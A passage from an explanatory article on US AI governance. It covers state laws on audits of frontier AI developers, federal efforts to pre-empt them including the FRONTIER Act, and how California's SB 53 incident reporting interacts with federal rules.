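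American states are moving towards compulsory audits at different speeds. California's two laws of September 2026 set rules for auditors but don't require developers to hire one. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028. An audit can establish whether a company carried out the tests it described and reported the results accurately. But if the auditor's only standard is the developer's own framework, an ambiguous sentence will cause the same problem as it did in February, and an auditor paid by the developer will have to choose between two readings.

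### Federal moves to override the states

Congress could replace much of this state legislation. Under its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

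The FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, would override the state laws but have licensed outside bodies judge whether the largest developers reduce risk to acceptable levels. A weaker federal law could remove the duty to comply with a framework without a comparable replacement.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

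California's Office of Emergency Services may also accept federal incident reporting in place of the state's own if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose to report under the federal rules and then failed to meet them would still be breaking California law, and the Attorney General could sue.
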